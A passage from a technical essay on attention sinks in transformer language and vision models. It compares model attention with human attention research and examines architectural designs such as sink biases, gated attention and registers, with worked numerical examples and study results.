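If a concordance head finds no match, its attention has to go elsewhere, most likely to a sink. High attention to the sink would then mean that the check had failed. This is an inference, because the published account doesn't say where the remaining attention went. An attribution graph would contain little trace of the failed check, since an idle head produces no strong edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar problem with features, since their graphs contain only active ones, although an answer may depend on a feature that remained inactive.

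Interpreting a head's attention to the sink as a sign that the head is idle is safest for one head at one position, because an average over a whole text hides the few positions where the head was useful. That probably helps explain why removing sink connections hurt Pythia-160M so much.

### Sinks in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps, often in thousands of tokens, before they answer. Sinks can seriously distort attempts to find the important steps by adding up the attention each sentence receives from later ones, and removing the first token may not be enough to correct this. Wong and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-14B, two tokens from the chat template, the fixed text that formats a conversation, were sinks in the same layers as BOS. The model's secondary sinks appeared much later, within the reasoning.

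Suppose a later sentence gives 0.60 of its attention to BOS and 0.20 to a secondary sink, the newline at the end of step 3. The words in steps 1 to 4 get 0.02, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.03. If a researcher removes BOS but counts the newline as part of step 3, that step gets 57.5% of the remaining attention and looks like the most important one. If the researcher removes the newline too, step 2 gets 60% and step 3 gets 15%.

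Removing the newline is justified only if its vector contains nothing useful about step 3. That is likely for a secondary sink, but an ordinary punctuation sink might hold a summary of the step. In that case, the filtered ranking would underestimate step 3.

A better test of whether step 3 mattered is to replace the newline's value with one from a different solution, as in the test described earlier for full stops. If the model's next step doesn't change, the attention that the newline received is no evidence that step 3 mattered. Blocking attention to step 3 wouldn't answer the question, because it would also increase the weights on all the other words.

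## Comparisons with human attention

When researchers add up the attention that a word or reasoning step receives, they treat attention as a sign of interest, which it often is when a person looks at something. Studies have compared language models with people on memory tests, eye movements and colour naming. Similar behaviour may or may not come from similar mechanisms, and attention sinks are one place where the mechanisms can differ.

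### Capacity, selection and control

Psychologists use "attention" for several abilities. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes what they have in common as the flexible control of limited computational resources. For example, the eye sees fine detail only in a small central area, so a person must choose where to look. A bright or moving object can capture attention automatically. Goals can also direct it, so people look at the same picture differently when they have different questions about it. Attention can also mean general alertness, which is lower in a drowsy person.

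A softmax head resembles human attention most closely in its selectivity. The more weight it gives to one token, the less it has for the others, and which tokens get the most weight depends on the context.

Transformer attention is limited in a different way from human attention. A head's weights always sum to 1, whereas a person's total attention can fall as they become less alert. Giving a token little weight saves no computation, because the model has already computed that token's key, value and score. Each head also has its own total, so when one of BERT-base's 144 heads attends to the separator, the other 143 still have their full weight to distribute.

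Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B's predictions got worse when they dropped the first tokens from its cache. If a sink used up a scarce resource, removing it should have left more for useful words and improved the predictions. Yu and colleagues did improve accuracy, but only by reducing attention to later sinks.

The comparison is also weak when it comes to what controls attention. Lindsay argues that self-attention, the kind used in transformers, has no obvious component that directs it according to the needs of the output. That criticism applies less to models such as GPT-2 and Llama, because their queries depend on all the preceding text, so an instruction at the start can influence where later tokens attend.

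Lindsay suggests that self-attention is closest to priming, in which an earlier stimulus changes how a person processes a later one. For example, people recognize "doctor" faster after "hospital" than after "school". The comparison fits a head that copies information from a related word, but not a sink on a BOS token, because priming depends on what the earlier word was and BOS has the same vector in every text.

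### Memory for lists

People recalling a list of words tend to do best on the first few (the primacy effect) and the last few (the recency effect), so plotting recall against position gives a U-shaped curve. According to *Memoria* (2023), the usual explanations are that people have more chances to rehearse the early words, which helps move them into long-term memory, and that the last words are still in short-term memory.

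Language models often use information at the start or end of a long text better than information in the middle. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) asked whether this pattern could arise from what a task requires a model to remember. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using two tasks from memory research. In free recall, the model must output the whole list in any order. In running span, it must output only the last $n$ words, with $n$ from 1 to 7. If each $n$ is equally likely, the model needs the last word every time but the seventh from last only one time in seven.

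They then looked for layers in which a head gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, and disrupted attention in those layers with dropout, which randomly sets values to zero. The results for each task were as follows:

| Training task | Recall after training | Effect of disrupting the layers with sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | Near-perfect, usually starting from the beginning of the list | Largest loss at the first token; GPT-2 models also lost accuracy across the list |
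| Running span | Better for words nearer the end | No significant change |
| Both together | U-shaped in GPT-2; near-perfect in Llama, starting from either end | GPT-2 models lost accuracy throughout, and the U-shape disappeared; Llama lost accuracy only near the beginning |

Salvatore and colleagues attribute recency to the running-span task, which rewards remembering recent words. Primacy is harder to explain because every word matters equally in free recall. They propose that primacy comes from this uniform demand combined with causal masking, and that attention sinks support it. They found a similar pattern when the models had to fill in missing parts of a sequence of symbols. Disrupting the sink layers made the GPT-2 models worse at this task when the missing part could come from anywhere, but not when it usually came from near the end.

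The models' primacy effect resembles the human one only loosely. After training on free recall alone, the models remembered nearly everything, so their primacy was a tendency to start with the first words, not better memory for them. Recall was U-shaped only when the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks.

Sinks formed in all the tasks, including running span, where the models showed recency instead of primacy. A sink is therefore not enough to produce primacy. It isn't necessary either, because Salvatore and colleagues found strong primacy in a recurrent network, which processes a list one word at a time. They found none in T5, whose encoder processes the list in both directions. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports a U-shaped curve in Falcon Mamba 7B, a state-space model, which has no attention heads and carries information forward in a compressed internal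 state.

The sink is also unlikely to hold information about the early words. Each list follows a start marker, so the sink is probably on that marker, whose vector is the same for every list. By contrast, a person who remembers the first word well has stored something about that word.

Salvatore and colleagues' best evidence that sinks help with recall comes from disrupting attention at single positions in GPT-2 Small. At most positions, this impaired recall only for nearby words, but at the first position it impaired recall of the whole list. They conclude that the sink helps the model retrieve information from the entire context. However, the no-op account would predict the same result if the attention weights on other tokens grew to compensate, because heads with nothing useful to add would start copying irrelevant words. Setting the sink's value vector to zero without changing the attention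 weights would help distinguish the two explanations. If recall stayed intact, the model would need the sink only to absorb attention.

The selective effect on free recall is harder to interpret because the tasks differ in difficulty as well as in range. A model must output 64 words in free recall and at most seven in the other task, so a small disturbance has many more chances to cause an error in free recall.

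Transformers keep the key and value of every earlier token without decay, so they don't face the problem that makes early words special for people. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025), a transformer solved a memory test perfectly, so the study couldn't assess whether the transformer had a primacy effect. *CogBattery* (2026), which gave language models a range of psychological tests, found a similar difference between models and people on a 16-word list. The models recalled 13.5 words on the first trial and did not improve with repetition, while people started at 7.2 and improved by about 1.5 words per trial.

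Models may attend to the right position even when they make the same mistakes as people. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 language models on the N-back task, in which a person or model sees a series of letters and must say whether the current one matches the letter $N$ places back. In the sequence B, K, B, the last letter is a match for $N = 2$. For $N = 1$ it is a lure, because it matches a letter at a neighbouring position. Like people, the models did worse as $N$ increased, and their errors were concentrated on lures.

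This could happen because heads can't focus precisely enough on the right letter, or because other letters interfere after the heads have found it. Gong found that the heads responsible for the task attended to the right letter on most of the matches that the models missed. Sharpening the heads' attention hardly helped, but suppressing the identity of the other letters improved performance in nearly all conditions. The errors alone could not have shown which explanation was correct, and the attention maps would have led a reader to expect correct answers in many cases where the models were wrong.

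### Where readers look

Eye tracking usually measures how long people look at each word in a text, which researchers can compare with a model's attention. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used recordings of 12 English speakers as they judged the sentiment of film reviews and looked for relations, such as a person's employer, in Wikipedia sentences. They calculated rank correlations between reading times and attention in the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and T5.

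Average attention in BERT's last layer had little or no correlation with reading times. Attention flow, which treats the weights in successive layers as the capacities of a network of pipes and calculates how much can flow back to each word, did better. Its correlation with reading times was about 0.6 for film reviews and 0.4–0.6 for Wikipedia across most sentence lengths.

Those correlations could arise even if models and people process text differently. On film reviews, a simple measure of word rarity predicted reading times better than attention flow did. Within a single word class, attention flow did much worse, with correlations of 0.16 for nouns, 0.16 for verbs and 0.12 for proper nouns. Much of the overall correlation therefore seems to come from differences between classes, such as nouns and prepositions.

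Brandl and colleagues left out the first and last positions of each sentence, partly because of the effects Clark and colleagues had found at BERT's special symbols. This is reasonable, since human readers don't see separators. But it removes the usual sinks, so the correlations describe only the remaining attention.

After sinks are removed, a head's attention can correlate strongly with human gaze even if very little attention remains. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the separator and 0.030, 0.015 and 0.005 to three words, which readers look at for 300, 200 and 100 milliseconds. Without the separator, the rank correlation is 1, although the three words receive only 5% of the head's attention. A gaze study that removes sinks can show that a head ranks words as readers do, but not that it uses them much.

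*OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which recorded people reading answers written by language models, reduced the influence of sinks in another way. It took attention scores from before the softmax and averaged them across the heads in each layer. In the earlier five-token example, the sink gets about 400 times as much weight as any other token, and the scores before the softmax greatly understate this difference. These scores are also not shares of attention, since adding the same number to all of a head's scores would leave its weights unchanged.

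Looking back at earlier words may be a better comparison for a model with causal masking. Lindsay notes that readers look back to clarify the text, for instance to find out who a pronoun refers to. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compared these backward eye movements with attention from each word to the words before it, using 7,421 word pairs.

A table of word pairs excludes attention to a BOS token but includes attention to the first word, even when that word is a sink. In a 20-word sentence, the first word appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, and a sink would give all 19 a high weight whether or not readers looked back at it. Comparing the results with and without those pairs would show how much the sink affects the correlation. If readers rarely return to the first word, including those pairs should lower the correlation.

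Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, went further and removed heads whose attention resembled people's. The task was to complete a pattern of symbols or words, such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. All 17 models they tested had "novelty heads", which attend most to the element that occurs only once. The attention of these heads varied from pattern to pattern much as people's gaze did.

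When Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 most novelty-like heads from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. Across the 17 models, removing novelty heads was also less damaging on average than removing random ones. These heads should matter for the answer if people and models solve the task in the same way, so the results suggest that they don't. The heads were also mostly expendable in eight other tasks, so they don't seem to be specialized for something else.

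Sinks may be part of the reason. Pinier and colleagues identified novelty heads by correlating each head's attention over the seven visible elements with a template, after adjusting for general positional preferences. As in the separator example, a head could match the template closely while giving nearly all its attention to a sink elsewhere in the prompt. Its attention over the visible elements would look human, but the head would contribute almost nothing. The length of its output vector would show whether this was the case.

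### The Stroop task

In the Stroop task, people see colour names printed in coloured ink and must name the ink colour. When the word "RED" is printed in blue, the correct answer is "blue", but reading is so automatic that people are slower and make more mistakes. Psychologists use the task to measure executive control, which includes the ability to suppress an automatic response to follow a goal.

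Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave this task to language models that accept images, using images that each contained one to 40 words. They published the full study under the same title in 2026. According to PNAS Nexus' summary of the study, *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named the ink correctly for 91% of mismatched words in lists of five, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. When a list contained both matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped to nearly zero. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 had similar difficulties. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

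The control conditions rule out some simple explanations. Interviewed by Dolan (2026) in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, Patel says the models were almost perfect when strings of the letter X replaced the words, so they could see the colours and keep their place in a list. High accuracy on matching words isn't informative, because a model that read the words would also get the colours right. The models weren't guessing on the mixed lists either, since guesses would sometimes have been right. They evidently went back to reading the words.

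Patel and colleagues conclude that transformer attention is fundamentally limited in resolving conflicts over long contexts. The models' behaviour fits that claim but doesn't show that attention heads are responsible. In psychology, "attention" means an ability that the Stroop task measures, while in a transformer it means a particular calculation. Accuracy on the task doesn't measure attention weights, which outside researchers can't access in GPT-4o or Claude.

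Several faults would produce the same wrong answers. A head might attend to the wrong part of the image. It might attend to the right part but copy both the word and the colour, and a later layer might then favour the word. The model can also attend to its own earlier answers, so after one mistake, heads that continue patterns could lead it to keep reading words. In Gong's results on the N-back task, heads found the right item and the model still answered wrongly. None of these faults has to involve an attention sink, and the Stroop results are equally compatible with sinks that do nothing and sinks that carry information.

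An open model would allow a direct test. If its heads still attended to the right part of the image when the model gave the wrong colour, the error would have to come from what the heads copied or from what later layers did with it.

Other behavioural studies make a fixed architectural limit less likely, though they used different versions of the task. In the text-based version in *CogBattery*, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching words to 55.5% on mismatched ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models' drop was 32 percentage points larger than people's, but the difference was only 8.9 points among models with at least 27 billion parameters. If attention itself imposed the limit, we wouldn't expect the difference to shrink so much in larger models.

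*What Color Is the Text?* (2025) found that open models gave the written word as the colour up to 91% less often when the prompt explained the Stroop effect. The prompt did not change the models' weights, so the models already had some ability to suppress reading, which the ordinary instruction did not bring out. However, they still did not reliably name the correct colour.

Patel's position in the interview is more moderate than the paper's conclusion. "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," he told Dolan, adding that more training data could probably make models reliable on longer lists. He considers such reliability a task-specific skill rather than the general control people have. The distinction may be right, but accuracy on one task can't establish it. Research on people has the same difficulty. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* notes that reaction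 times and error rates are poorly suited to identifying the mechanism behind the interference.

### Attention and interest

Thinking of attention as interest predicts the behavior of some heads fairly well. An induction head, for example, works somewhat like a person looking back for a relevant word, and changing that word changes what the head copies.

Comparing attention heads to human attention leads to two wrong predictions about sinks. The first is that replacing the sink token with a less interesting one should weaken the sink, but most heads in Llama 2 7B still had a sink on the first token when the whole text was random. The second is that a head should take a lot of information from a token it attends to so strongly. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was much shorter than those of other tokens, so the head takes little information from it.

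Gu and colleagues compare the first token's key to a bias. This comparison is a better guide to where the attention goes, because a bias doesn't depend on what the text is about. However, the comparison doesn't show what the head copies.

A reader who expects a model to attend to interesting words can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a dull word as a sink when its vector holds useful information. The word "a" held such information in the "Ivory Coast" example from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

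## Designs that give heads an explicit way to do nothing

An attention map doesn't show whether a head with 99% of its attention on the first token is idle, because the head uses the same mechanism to read a word and to avoid reading anything. Several designs give heads a separate way to output nothing. If models use this option, researchers can read a head's inactivity directly as a number, and the remaining attention should better indicate what the head copied.

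### Four designs

In a 2023 blog post, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

With this change, a head's weights can sum to less than 1. If all the scores are very negative, the denominator is close to 1, and every weight is close to zero, so the head's output is too. This is equivalent to adding an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero.

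The extra 1 is equivalent to a score of 0, so when four tokens also have scores of 0, it gets only a fifth of the weight. To raise its share to 0.990, the head would have to lower all four scores to about −6.

In gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, each head learns how strong this competitor should be. As *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes the design, every head has an additional trained score that competes with the ordinary positions in the softmax. If $b_h$ is this learned sink bias for head $h$, and $\varnothing$ stands for "no token", then

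$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad A_{i\varnothing} = \frac{e^{b_h}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

With a bias of 6 and four scores of 0, $A_{i\varnothing}$ is $403.4/407.4 \approx 0.990$, and each token gets about 0.002. A sink token with a score of 6 produced the same weights in the earlier example, but a researcher had to measure its value vector before concluding that the head was idle. A bias has no value vector, so 99% of the head's attention adds nothing to its output by construction.

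The formula can be rearranged to show that the bias is a kind of gate. If $\bar{o}_i$ is the output that ordinary softmax would give for the same scores, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, then

$$o_i = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}} - b_h\Big)\,\bar{o}_i$$

The head's gate opens when the tokens' combined match exceeds the bias. For four scores of 0 and a bias of 6, the logarithm of the summed exponentials is 1.39, the difference is −4.61 and the gate is 0.0098.

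The bias also makes the absolute size of the scores matter. In ordinary softmax, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention weights. With the bias, raising all four scores from 0 to 10 lowers the unassigned share from 0.990 to 0.005, so one strong feature in the query can switch on the whole head.

A fixed bias absorbs a smaller share of the attention weight as the text grows. With 1,000 tokens at a score of 0, a bias of 6 would absorb only 29%. A sink token's share shrinks in the same way, and in both designs the head has to learn lower scores for irrelevant tokens.

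Gated attention, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, leaves the softmax unchanged and reduces the head's output afterwards. Fesser and colleagues give the formula for a whole text, which for one position is

$$\tilde{o}_i = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is the layer's input at position $i$, $W_\theta$ is a trained matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If the gate's entries are all 0.01, the head outputs 1% of what it would otherwise.

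Gated attention can make the attention map harder to read. The weights still sum to 1, so a head may appear to concentrate on one word while its gate is almost closed and it outputs almost nothing. The map becomes informative only when a researcher multiplies it by the gate. The gate has a separate number for each entry of the head's output or, in a simpler version, one number for the whole head.

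The two designs also differ in what determines whether a head is active. With a learned sink bias, this depends on how well the available tokens match the query, whereas the gate in gated attention depends only on the vector at the current position. An induction head, for example, detects whether the current token occurred earlier by searching the context for it. A sink bias can keep the head inactive when the search finds no match, but a gate can use only the information about repetition that earlier layers have already added to the current vector.

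Register tokens are extra positions whose starting vectors $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are trained and the same for every input. The model processes the longer sequence $(x_1, \dots, x_n, r_1, \dots, r_m)$ with ordinary attention and discards the registers at the end. In a language model with causal masking, registers have to come first so that every token can attend to them, which puts them where BOS usually is.

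Like any other token, a register has a value vector, which training can make short or long. Researchers can look for sinks at the registers, but they still have to find out what each sink does. In a version of DINOv2-giant with four registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers took over nearly all the attention that sinks had received. Most of the register sinks had short value vectors, as expected of a no-op. A smaller group had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every patch.

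### A sink as a threshold

The most direct evidence that a learned sink bias can help interpretability comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few enough connections for a researcher to trace.

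Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else held at its average activation. The circuits it found in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

Gao and colleagues gave each head in some of their sparse models a learned sink bias. They found that it led to cleaner attention circuits without much effect on the loss. This is encouraging but hard to evaluate, because they mention it in a single sentence and don't say how they judged cleanness.

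The task is to close a Python list. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs one closing bracket, while a list inside another list may need two, which the model writes as a single token. The circuit has three steps:

1. **Detecting brackets.** The vector for an opening bracket activates three coordinates of the residual stream, and a head in layer 2 combines them in its value vector.
2. **Counting.** This head has queries close to zero and nearly constant keys, so it attends evenly to the whole text. Its output is the average of the bracket signal over all tokens, and the circuit uses this average as a measure of nesting depth.
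3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. In a flat list, the tokens' scores are far below the sink bias and the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list, the scores are far above the bias, and the head's output leads the model to predict two brackets.

Invented numbers show how the threshold works. Suppose an opening bracket has a signal of 1 and every other token has a signal of 0. Let every token's score in the second head be 100 times the average signal, and let the sink bias be 11. A flat list of 20 tokens with one opening bracket has an average of 0.05 and scores of 5. The tokens together then get $20e^5/(e^{11} + 20e^5) \approx 0.05$ of the attention. The table compares this with three other texts:

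| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average signal | Attention to tokens | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.09 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.88 | Two (wrong) |

The failures in the last two rows follow from how the circuit works. The first head measures the density of brackets rather than their number, so a long list weakens the signal, and an unmatched bracket earlier in the text adds to it.

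Gao and colleagues found both failures in the real model. When they put unmatched brackets in a code comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets. When they made nested lists very long, the full model predicted one bracket instead of two. The error closely followed the strength of the depth signal.

This is good evidence of behaviour-level interpretability, because the description predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those it was based on. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. That suggests the weakness is not unique to sparse models, although the dense models may not use a sink as their threshold.

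The averaging head causes the dilution, which would occur with any fixed threshold. The learned bias lets a researcher say exactly when the second head switches on. An ordinary sink token could serve the same purpose, but the researcher would also have to explain the token's key and check that its value was close to zero.

The second head's inactive state is also part of the computation. When most of its attention goes to the sink instead of to tokens, the circuit has in effect classified the list as flat. An analysis that left out the sink and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 would lose the distinction between flat and nested lists.

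Gao and colleagues described a readable attention circuit in another sparse model, which had no sink bias. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end. This task always has an opening mark, so the head never needs to be idle.

### How far to trust the sparse circuits

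Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Most of their models had eight layers and a context length of 256 tokens. It remains difficult to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the researchers don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

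Interpreting the circuits also took a lot of manual work. The team chose three that looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have a further 1,217 connections.

To leave those parts out, the researchers had to rescale two of the remaining signals. They tested whether this was reasonable by replacing what layer 3 added to the depth signal with a linear function of what layer 2 had added. The model's loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero. Layer 3 was therefore mostly repeating what layer 2 had added.

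A compact circuit can still be unfaithful, meaning that it solves the task differently from the full model. Jacob Drori raised this objection to weight-sparse circuits in 2026. The search algorithm looks for any subset of the model that performs the task and then adjusts the scale of the subset's predictions, so it might find a subset that succeeds in a way the full model never uses.

As one check against this, Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit's nodes from the full model, and its performance on the task fell sharply. The full model therefore depends on these nodes, but they could still have different roles there.

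The researchers acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable, and that a supposedly irrelevant part can take any value it had during training without affecting the result. The circuits met the first condition for only some tasks. In early experiments, the second was much harder to meet than the weaker test the researchers relied on, which holds irrelevant parts at their average.

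Replacing a head's output with its average can hide the effect of a sink. Suppose a head outside the circuit outputs the same vector on every input. Its average output is that vector, so the replacement changes nothing. The circuit could depend on the vector even though it doesn't include the head. Setting the head's output to zero would reveal the dependence.

The description of the bracket circuit is better supported than most, because its predictions held in the full model. It seems unlikely that an unfaithful description would predict two unusual failures by luck, especially since the errors varied with the signal that the description identified.

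Other evidence that sparse models are interpretable doesn't depend on finding circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short program that would pick out such places. The weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only where the program applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

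In the strictest version of the test, 15.0% of the nonzero weights passed in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. Those two models differ in much more than sparsity, so the fairer comparison is between two models with the same architecture that Drori trained on simple stories. In those, 9.6% of weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

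The result supports the idea that sparse weights are easier to understand, but it only describes when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested only weights in feed-forward layers, so their study provides no evidence about attention or sinks.

### Heads that keep the first-token sink

Some heads make little use of a sink bias even when they have one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes a pilot model with 10 billion parameters and gpt-oss-style sink biases. In some heads, the bias absorbed much of the attention that had gone to the first token. In others it received little, and the first token remained the main sink. The biases did not consistently improve the model's predictions on text from agent tasks, so the final design omits them.

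They didn't measure the first token's value vectors, which might have shown why some heads kept using it as a sink. A head that broadcasts a constant vector can't replace its sink with a bias, because a bias has no value vector to copy. Some heads may also have kept the sink because a bias has the same score for every query, while a sink token's score can vary between queries. Or the two options may have worked equally well, and training led to one in some heads and the other in the rest.

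When a head also uses the first token as a sink, the share of attention it leaves unassigned understates its inactivity. Suppose a head leaves 0.30 of its attention unassigned, gives 0.65 to the first token and gives 0.05 to everything else. Counting only the unassigned share as inactive would make the head 70% active. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head is only about 5% active. Researchers studying such a model therefore have to check both kinds of sink.

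Gated attention has had more success in reducing first-token attention. Qiu and colleagues tested several kinds of gate in a model with 15 billion parameters. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, reproduce these results:

| Gate | Attention to the first token (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 |
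| On the head's output, separate for each head | 4.8 | 94 |
| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 |
| On the values | 29.7 | 125 |
| Independent of the input | 36.4 | 471 |

The pattern fits the no-op account. Only the gate that each head can close at a particular position nearly eliminates the sink. One gate shared by all heads can't replace each head's sink, because heads need to be idle at different positions. A gate on the values changes what a token contributes to every later position, so it can't switch a head off for one query and on for another. A gate that doesn't depend on the input has the same value at every position.

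The fourth row also shows that sinks can remain when massive activations shrink. With a gate on the values, the largest activation fell by 88%, but the first token still received almost 30% of the attention. Sun and colleagues found the same in their normalization experiments.

Rizwan and colleagues asked whether gating still works in models that read a million tokens, such as Kimi K3, which combines gated attention with layers that carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. Their September 2026 paper reports experiments only on models of about a million parameters, trained on texts of 96 tokens and tested on texts of up to 768. For Kimi K3 itself, they published a plan with thresholds fixed in advance. They would count the sink as gone if the first token received less than 5% of attention at every length, and as still present if it received more than 20% at any length.

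In the small models, gating lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%. That difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, since three runs of the ungated model gave shares of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the model that Qiu and colleagues trained. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it shows that a model can contain a gate without using it to replace the sink. Researchers need to check the trained gate values as well as the architecture.

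A second experiment by Rizwan and colleagues produced a much clearer difference. They kept the ungated architecture and changed what the model had to predict. The task was to find a value that the text had paired with a given key. The model gave 31.6% of its attention to the first token when it also had to predict the next token throughout the text, but 4.9% when it had to predict only the answer. The lower figure was almost the same in all three training runs. The model found the right value about equally often in both cases.

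This makes sense if sinks are mainly useful at positions where a head has nothing to add but the model still has to make a prediction. Irrelevant additions do less harm at positions that don't count towards the loss. Sun and colleagues saw a similar drop when they left the early part of each text out of the loss. However, both models answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and guessing among the values in the text would have given 25%, so neither had learned the task well.

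The same paper shows how a sink can seem to fade in longer texts. The ungated model gave the first token 31.6% of its attention at 96 tokens and 12.6% at 768. An even split would have given it 1.0% and 0.13%, so the first token's share grew from about 30 times an even share to about 97 times. A low percentage at a million tokens could be misleading for the same reason.

### What gating changed in vision models

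Gating lets a head do nothing, but it does not replace a broadcast. To study both functions, Fesser and colleagues trained four large vision transformers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. One was a standard model, one had gated attention, one had a "global pathway" meant to replace a broadcast sink, and one had both the gates and the pathway.

The global pathway combines information from all the patches into one vector and adds it to each patch:

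$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_V x_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W_O\, g$$

The weights $\pi_j$ come from a softmax over the patches and are the same for every receiving patch. The gate $\gamma_i$ controls how much of the shared vector $g$ patch $i$ receives. Because $g$ has no position in the sequence, no patch has to become a sink to deliver it.

The researchers first tried the pathway on their synthetic broadcast task, in which a model must copy one token's content to all the others. Adding the pathway was not enough to reduce the attention on the source token, which still received up to 0.91 of the total in the second layer.

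They then added a training penalty on the part of the attention output that was the same for every token. The largest share of attention that any token received fell to 0.06 in both layers, while the model's error stayed at about 0.14. Removing the attention output now made little difference. Replacing $g$ with the vector from another sequence changed the model's output in nearly the expected direction, with a cosine of 0.89. The broadcast had moved to $g$, where a researcher could read and change it, but only because the penalty discouraged sending it through the attention output.

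In the vision transformers, they counted how many heads had a sink for each image. A head qualified if at least 90% of positions gave half or more of their attention to the same token. They called a sink "NOP-like" if its value vector was at most a fifth as long as the average of the others, and "broadcast-like" if it was at least half as long. The table also gives two measures of how useful the models' representations were. The first is accuracy at naming the object in a photograph, and the second is a score for labelling the regions of a scene, with a maximum of 1:

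| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast-like sinks per image | Object accuracy | Scene labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.602 | 0.212 |
| Gated attention | 0.00 | 3.80 | 0.610 | 0.216 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.549 | 0.181 |
| All three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.606 | 0.217 |

Gating eliminated the few no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast-like sinks about fortyfold. Fesser and colleagues conclude that once a model has an explicit way to suppress a head, it carries out more of its shared computation through them. Adding the global pathway and the penalty to the gated model removed 86% of the broadcast-like sinks.

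The evidence is stronger for the rise in broadcast-like sinks than for the drop in no-op sinks. When the researchers required every position, rather than 90% of them, to give the sink at least half its attention, the standard model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so gating had almost none to remove. The rise in broadcast-like sinks appeared under every rule they tried, but 3.80 is still small compared with the 368 heads each model had in the layers they counted.

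The classification may also be misleading because it uses the length of the sink's value vector and ignores the gate. If the gate is almost closed, the head adds almost nothing, however long that vector is. Some of the new broadcast-like sinks could therefore belong to idle heads that no longer need a short value vector. Measuring each head's output after the gate would show which heads are idle.

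The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, and the two with the global pathway started from different scaling settings than the other two. The model with the ungated pathway had the fewest broadcast-like sinks but performed worst on both measures, so a low sink count is evidently a poor sign of a good model.

### Better predictions, smaller numbers and easier reading

Developers have several reasons to replace sinks, and success in one respect doesn't imply success in another.

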